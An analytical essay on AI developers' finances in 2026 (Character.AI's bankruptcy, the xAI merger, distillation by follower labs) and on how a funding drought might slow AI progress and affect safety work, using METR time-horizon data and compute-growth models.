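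The market for AI companion apps was growing. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that these apps earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as three years earlier. Character.AI had millions of users but earned too little from each.

Character's lack of money began with weak earnings and then weakened the company. Many employees left because they "began questioning Character's long-term viability". Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's theory of financing risk depends on this kind of damage.

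Character.AI's bankruptcy is weak evidence of an AI bubble, though Koebler calls it one of the first dominoes to fall in one. The company had left the frontier two years before it failed. OpenAI's customers also covered less than half of its costs, but its revenue was growing quickly and investors were still paying for the rest.

It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, under a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it looks for a buyer. A newly created company called Smirks and Pangs made the first bid for the app, at $10 million. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Harrison Dupré (2026) identifies the investment firm Octave Advisors as the bidder's backer.

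Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, according to Character.AI's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had demanded in 2025 that Character.AI stop using its characters, is paying another $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims.

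The two bids total about $52 million, which would have covered about six months of losses. The total is 2 percent of the valuation at which Google's money had bought out the investors, but this comparison exaggerates the fall in value because the company still had its founders and research team in 2024.

The sale is not final. The court will consider it on December 7 and 8. Forty-two state attorneys general have tried to block it over children's data. Character.AI says no minors' accounts will pass to the buyer.

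### xAI merged before it ran out

A merger can replace outside investors with a parent company. SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. xAI had just raised $20 billion, so it could still find investors. But it was reportedly burning about $1 billion a month and wanted to build much larger data centres than the $20 billion would pay for.

Elon Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX, so no independent buyer tested the price of their merger. The merger gave xAI a claim on the money SpaceX raised in its June listing, but Grok still trailed the leading models.

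### Following the frontier cheaply

Money does not decide everything, since several developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute are not far behind them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how they manage this, starting from the fact that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

What counts is the compute each developer has and how much capability it gets from each unit:

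remaining gap = (C_L / C_F) × (e_L / e_F)

C is compute and e is efficiency, for the leader (L) and the follower (F). The follower catches up only if its efficiency improves more than the leader's. The multipliers below are illustrative.

| What happens | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ×1 | ×1 | 10 |
| Both adopt a new method | ×3 | ×3 | 10 |
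| Both adopt a method that works better at large scale | ×3 | ×2 | 15 |
| The follower trains on the leader's outputs | ×1 | ×4 | 2.5 |

A follower can first try to invent better methods. Scarcity encourages this, and a risky idea that fails wastes less money on a small training run than on a huge one. DeepSeek has produced several well-known techniques for saving compute. But testing ideas also takes compute, and followers have less of it.

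Rich developers can also pay for talent. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Some methods also bring larger gains as training runs grow, including the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Google invented the transformer, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering.

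Copying a model is quicker than inventing one. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, several other developers had similar models, some trained with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research. The leaders can also read the followers' papers and soon use the same methods on their larger computers.

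The third route, distillation, favours followers most clearly. A developer collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model on them. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8 percent, so distillation can't give a small model all of the stronger model's abilities.

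Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets developers build a broadly capable model with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. One of its examples, Olmo 3, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. Distilled models also tend to do better on the tests their developers aimed at than on other work, and they still need a lot of trial-and-error training to reason well. Epoch AI concludes that followers probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though it allows that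 a large breakthrough could change this.

### How far behind the followers are

Measurements from late 2026 show the best followers very close behind the leading developers. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public closed models by about three months on general benchmarks, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed them by about six. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity.

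Moonshot has little cash but is only three months behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which is the best evidence against the claim that money decides who stays at the frontier.

The three-month figure omits several things, most of which make the gap look smaller than it is. It compares only publicly available models, and the leading developers have stronger ones they have not released. Distillation also makes it easy to prepare a model narrowly in ways that raise its benchmark scores, which may be one reason the gap is longer in cybersecurity.

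The capability gap implied by a lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If progress became twice as fast, a steady three-month lag would mean a gap twice as large.

The open-weight lag also depends on what developers choose to publish. Alibaba has moved towards keeping more of its models closed, and Meta has wavered. If Moonshot stopped publishing its models' weights, the lag could increase suddenly even though no developer had become less capable.

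A three-month lag also matters commercially, because a typical frontier version loses half of its revenue share on OpenRouter in that time. A follower therefore reaches the leaders' level about when customers are moving on to something better, though it can still compete on price. Followers that train on a leader's answers also need a leader to learn from, so their success does not show that the frontier would advance on small budgets.

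### Would a drought leave fewer leaders?

If investors withdrew from the whole industry, many people would expect the strongest developers to gain from it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Weaker developers depend more on outside money, so a drought hurts them first.
2. They can't replace the lost compute with better ideas.
3. When they fail, their staff and chips pass to the leaders.
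4. A drought therefore leaves fewer developers at the frontier, further ahead of everyone else.

**Who depends on outside money.** S&P Global's review of AI funding gives the first premise some support. Investors have concentrated on very large rounds for a few laboratories and small early rounds for specialists, leaving companies in the middle struggling to raise more. Leading developers can also try to make it harder for rivals to raise money. Lazzaro cites a *Financial Times* report that Sam Altman asked OpenAI's investors in 2024 not to back competitors such as Anthropic and xAI. Both raised far more afterwards, so the request achieved little while money was plentiful, though it might work better when funding is scarce.

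But the leaders also have the largest fixed obligations. S&P Global warned in February that frontier laboratories had committed to spending multiples of even their most optimistic revenue forecasts. The warning now looks too pessimistic about Anthropic, whose commitments to the end of 2030 average about 1.4 times its revenue run rate in October. It is more accurate for OpenAI because its Oracle contract is so large.

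A small laboratory may be much safer. With $1 billion in the bank and costs of $20 million a month, it could wait four years for investors to return. OpenAI expects to burn the same amount in about eight days. The premise holds for a comparison with Google, which can pay from its own profits, but not for one between OpenAI and a small laboratory with few commitments. Surviving a funding shortage would not, however, put that laboratory at the frontier.

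**Whether ideas can replace compute.** Epoch AI's analysis supports the second premise, at least for a tenfold gap. The best objection is that a funding shortage would change the gap. If developers cut their orders, compute would become cheaper, and a newcomer without old contracts would benefit most.

Suppose a leader has contracted for $50 billion of compute a year and an entrant can spend $5 billion. If the market price of compute halves, the entrant's money buys twice as much, while the leader keeps paying the agreed price. The leader's compute advantage falls from tenfold to fivefold. The leader could restore it by buying another $25 billion of compute a year at the new price. Anthropic and Google could afford that for a year or two, but OpenAI probably could not in a funding drought.

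One weakness of the objection is that the entrant needs $5 billion when hardly anyone is investing. Cheap chips would mostly help developers that raised money early or, like DeepSeek, have a patient owner, but they would also help the richest buyers. A long funding shortage could therefore narrow the gap between OpenAI and a few well-funded challengers while Google moved further ahead of them all.

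In the 2024 cases, staff moved to richer companies. Britain's competition authority treated Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team as a merger because the staff and their knowledge were the core of the business. But the richer companies are not all leaders. Microsoft hired Inflection's team and Amazon hired Adept's, and neither company has a model among the best in late 2026. Of the three, only Google, which rehired Shazeer and gave him a leading role on its Gemini models, is at the frontier, and it had thousands of other researchers.

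People also leave the leaders to start new companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* lists several newer start-ups with similar origins, including Ilya Sutskever's and Mira Murati's. Axios also warns that promising start-ups may end up selling to the giants because they lack resources. That risk would be greater in a drought, when researchers who lost their jobs would struggle to raise money for new companies. So the premise about staff is more convincing for a drought than the record of the past two years suggests.

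It is less convincing on chips. Cloud companies own many of the chips that developers use and rent them to whoever pays. In a shortage, that favours leaders such as Anthropic, which took over capacity from xAI. Cloud companies would welcome smaller customers too if there were a glut.

The conclusion also depends on which developers fail. The British authority allowed the Inflection deal because Inflection had put little competitive pressure on anyone, so its loss made little difference. The same is true of most developers that would fail first in a funding shortage. The industry would lose possible future challengers, as Anthropic once was, but the leading group would not change.

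If OpenAI failed, only Anthropic and Google would remain at the frontier. But a larger company would probably buy its models and hire its researchers long before it closed. Microsoft already owns part of OpenAI and could afford to keep the team together, which might preserve a third leader under a different owner. However, Microsoft hired nearly everyone at Inflection, and more than two years later it still relies on other companies for its best models.

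## How a drought changes the pace of AI progress

Even if every leading developer survives a funding drought, they may improve their models more slowly. The slowdown would take time to appear because a developer has to order compute, wait for suppliers to install the chips, and run experiments on them before it trains and releases a model. Money that investors provided before the drought would fund most of the models released in its first year.

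### The delay between money and models

| Step | Rough delay | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Funding to orders | Weeks for a developer with little cash, a year or more for one with large reserves | Cash in hand and payments already promised |
| Orders to working chips | 6 to 30 months for new data centres, almost none for spare capacity | Supplies of chips, buildings and power |
| Chips to better methods | Several months | Time needed for experiments |
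| Methods to a released model | At least three months | The final training run and testing |

Building data centres is the slowest step in producing a new model. TeraWulf's Kentucky lease, for example, delivers its capacity between six months and two and a half years after the company disclosed the lease. Epoch AI estimates that training a model takes three months if the developer already understands the method. If a developer cuts its orders for new data centres as soon as a drought begins, its released models will probably show the first effects about a year later and the full effects after about three years.

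Research can slow much sooner at a developer that rents spare capacity, because it can let those rentals lapse within months. About half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was for such rentals. A developer that needs cash can also move chips from research to serving customers almost immediately. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, uses 60 for research, and receives another 50 under existing contracts. If it now needs 90 of its 150 units to serve customers, it still has only 60 for research, even though its total compute has grown by half.

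Existing contracts and rising revenue can keep compute growing after fundraising stops. Anthropic's compute should keep growing for at least a year without new investors, because its commitments for the year to September 2027 are about 1.8 times its recent rate of compute spending and it has the revenue and cash to pay for them. OpenAI is more vulnerable, because it can't carry out its plans without raising much more money.

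This assumes that suppliers can deliver. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites a European Central Bank finding that in 2026 most of the largest US cloud companies began investing more cash than their operations bring in. They increasingly borrow the difference, so a drought in lending could delay chips even for a developer with plenty of money.

### Why capability grows in proportion to compute

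*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how slower growth in compute would affect AI capability. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which may be much longer than the model takes.

The research organisation METR produces these measurements. It gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success on this curve. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, this was about two hours and 17 minutes.

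From 2019 to 2025, time horizon doubled about every seven months, and R&D compute also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues connect the two with a pair of equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Time horizon |
| C | Compute for training |
| E | Compute for experiments |
| A | Quality of methods, as a multiplier on training compute |
| F | The function that turns effective compute into time horizon |
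| β | How much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve |
| λ | How strongly extra experiments speed up the search for methods |

In the first equation, a method that doubles A has the same effect as doubling the training compute. In the second, methods improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, and more slowly once they have used up the easier ideas.

Let ε be the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and methods stay the same. The first equation then gives

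growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Dividing the second equation by A shows that methods improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires

growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

When compute is growing quickly, the rate of improvement settles near this value within months. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of R&D compute, both grow as fast as the total. Combining the equations gives the main result:

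growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ / β) × growth of R&D compute

Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the ratio between their growth rates must have been roughly constant. If that ratio stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.9. On these figures, 10 percent more R&D compute lengthens time horizon by about 9 percent. Roughly half of the gain comes from larger training runs and half from better methods found through extra experiments.

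Halving the growth rate of compute is much milder than halving compute itself. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at nearly the same pace. At half that growth rate, compute would still increase by about 80 percent a year.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family come in different sizes but share nearly the same methods, so differences in time horizon should come mostly from compute. If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

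The data came close to this pattern. The researchers had 30 data points and let each combination of model family and test have its own starting level. A single shared slope then explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation. Llama models of every size had trained on the same text, which is an inefficient use of compute for some sizes. Adjusting for this kind of inefficiency raised that share to 94.9 percent.

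Two families are a small sample, however, and their models are much weaker than today's. The researchers estimated some time horizons from other test scores and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. The lines also flatten slightly at the top, which suggests that extra compute brings smaller gains at larger scales. A curve that allows for this fits better, with an R² of 0.972, and under it a slowdown delays one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

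The test also covers only half of the argument. Methods barely differ within a family, so the test cannot show whether compute for experiments determines how quickly methods improve.

### What a slowdown would cost

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, under which compute grows at about its usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They forecast that AI will be able to do one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80 percent reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. OpenAI's projections did not assume a funding drought, so a drought could cause longer delays.

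A simpler example shows where such delays come from. A working day is 8 hours and a working month about 160, so going from one-day to one-month tasks requires a 20-fold increase in task length, or about 4.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes about 30 months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the full increase takes about 60.

Time horizon has been growing faster than that. In January, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) had reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

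| Doubling time | From one-day to one-month tasks | With half the compute growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 30 months | 60 months | 30 months |
| 4.3 months | 18.5 months | 37 months | 18.5 months |
| 3.6 months | 15.5 months | 31 months | 15.5 months |

These doubling times are more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the latest pace, an error that large would move a forecast date by about four months.

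Some doublings are harder than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in earlier years may have come from crossing this easy range, so that growth is a less certain guide to progress on longer tasks.

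The delay also depends on whether the drought cuts compute once or slows its growth. If developers lose two thirds of their planned compute once and it then grows at 3.3 times a year again, they reach each level of compute about 11 months late, and the delay stays that long. If the growth rate falls, the delay gets longer every year.

If R&D compute stopped growing, the proportional rule would predict no progress, because it leaves out the period of adjustment. Researchers with the same chips every year would still find better methods, but at a falling rate. With λ set to 1 for illustration, the original equations imply that time horizon would grow by about 40 percent in the first year and 20 percent in the second, instead of more than tripling each year.

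Anthropic's contracts protect it from the worst of these cases. The payments due in the year to September 2027 imply that its compute spending will grow roughly 2.6 times a year from the third quarter of 2026. After that, committed payments rise by only about 27 percent a year. If each dollar also buys 30 percent more compute every year, Anthropic's compute would grow at about the historical rate in the first period and at about 40 percent of that rate in the second. To avoid the slowdown, Anthropic would need to sign new contracts during 2027 and keep research's share of its chips from falling.

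### When AI systems do the research

The model's most disputed assumption is that only compute limits how fast methods improve. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI methods so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips.

The paper also tests a version of its model in which research depends on staff as well as compute. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and at that rate halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. But this version counts only human researchers. If AI agents increased the effective amount of research labour tenfold a year, the same equation would give a slowdown of only about a quarter.

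AI agents already do a substantial part of AI research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks given to them in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so the models may have improved less than these figures suggest. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though the company based these figures partly on Claude's own ratings.

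METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, concludes from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have.

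Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The speed of recent progress is further evidence that something besides compute is contributing. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, so R&D compute would have to grow about as fast if the old relationship still held. Anthropic's total spending on compute grew about 4.5-fold a year between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, partly because it paid higher prices. Better chips would make compute grow faster than spending, but probably not tenfold a year.

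Besides AI assistance, another possible explanation is that developers have expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, from a small base. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 once this training took up a sizeable share of compute. The November measurements show no sign of a slowdown yet.

A feedback loop without more chips would need AI research labour to improve very quickly. Suppose compute stays flat and effective research labour grows in step with the quality of methods. Progress then accelerates only if

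α × λ / β > 1

where α is the weight of labour in research. With the estimates that Whitfill and colleagues use, 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, the result is 0.64, so progress keeps slowing. To accelerate, each 1 percent improvement in methods would have to raise effective labour by about 1.6 percent or more. That is possible if better methods produce cleverer AI researchers as well as more of them, but these estimates come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

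AI agents still have weaknesses as researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. METR still rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above its standard for this work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' judgement. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind the growth in agents' output because research has many other bottlenecks.

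Agents run on compute, so a drought would limit them too. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, or about $600,000 over a working year. Developers would probably protect this spending. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent was willing to give up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents.

Agents can also save compute. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. A faster program lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips, which they need to do when money is short. But the study covered only one task, and its result was easy to measure.

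The proportional rule probably overstates how much a compute slowdown would delay progress today. It is still useful as a cautious estimate for work that agents do badly, such as choosing which experiments to run.

### How forecasters treat a crash

In 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its mind about slower compute growth. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that if progress continued at its current rate, the advance from full automation of coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. They expected it to happen later because they thought compute and staff would grow more slowly, but they had not yet accounted for AI's help with research. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because METR's measurements showed faster progress.

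By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress. They did not make an exception for a financial crash, and there is a good reason not to. Funding takes time to affect models, so a drought that began in December 2026 would have little effect on the compute available for most of 2027.

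The same timing matters for forecasting when AI could do month-long tasks. If the time horizon doubles every seven months from GPT-5's level in August 2025, it would reach one month in early 2029. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one month in mid-2027, too soon for a new drought to delay it much.

That may be too optimistic about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from test scores with results on tasks inside companies. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates from tests were 33 times as long as the time horizon on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as on Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would lag the tests by 18 months. If compute growth halved, the lag would be 36 months. Naam also found that the gap was growing. If he is right, a drought could still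 delay AI systems that do a month of real research by themselves.

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that a crash would mean AI with human-level abilities is much further away, because there would be no bubble if large language models were a quick route to it. This would be convincing if investors sold because models had stopped improving, but in November 2026 they had other reasons. Croucher attributes much of the sell-off to expensive borrowing, with the interest rate on ten-year US government debt near 5 percent. Meanwhile, Nvidia's revenue had more than doubled in a year. Such a crash is a reason to expect less compute, but it is weak evidence of how far current methods can go.

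### Whether a drought would make AI safer

Slower progress would give researchers and governments more time before AI systems become dangerously capable. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to ensure that an AI able to replace their best researchers would act as its developers intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, since AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the most serious risks, but most such measures were still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some into law.

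Extra time helps only if the work continues:

safety work before a milestone = yearly effort × years until the milestone

If AI systems reach one-month tasks in 60 months instead of 30, a developer that cuts its yearly safety effort by 40 percent still does 20 percent more safety work before then. If it cuts the effort by 60 percent, it does 20 percent less.

A developer that is short of money has reasons to cut safety research, which rarely brings in revenue quickly. It also has less time for testing. One of METR's time horizon evaluations takes at least one to two weeks, and in two weeks OpenAI burns about $1.7 billion at its expected 2026 rate. Delaying a release also loses revenue for a developer whose current model is losing customers to newer ones.

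The evidence that a shortage of money makes developers less careful is mostly indirect. Less than two weeks after its listing, Anthropic postponed training its next model. This fits the idea that rich companies can be more cautious, but it does not show that Anthropic would have gone ahead if it had had less money. Character.AI's bankruptcy created a risk that children's data would pass to a buyer, but this was a privacy risk, and the company had already left the frontier.

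A well-funded developer may still withhold information. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment at a time when investors were eager to buy its shares, and said it did so to avoid helping other developers. A developer at risk of running out of money might share even less with outside testers.

A drought could slow safety research. OpenAI hopes to use automated researchers to make AI systems safer and to build defences against dangerous ones, but these researchers would have to compete for scarce compute. Public support might weaken too. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* makes the plausible but untested prediction that after a crash people would dismiss warnings about AI as a sales tactic, which would make new laws harder to pass.

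The effects of a drought also come in a bad order for safety. Developers face pressure to save money or release early as soon as they fail to raise enough, but slower growth in compute takes a year or more to affect released models. The risks would therefore rise before progress slowed. If automated AI researchers appear in 2027, the slowdown may come too late to allow extra time to prepare for them.

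Lifland and colleagues instead call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause could slow every leading developer at once without cutting their safety budgets. A drought would mainly slow the developers that need investors, while Google could keep training new models with its advertising profits.
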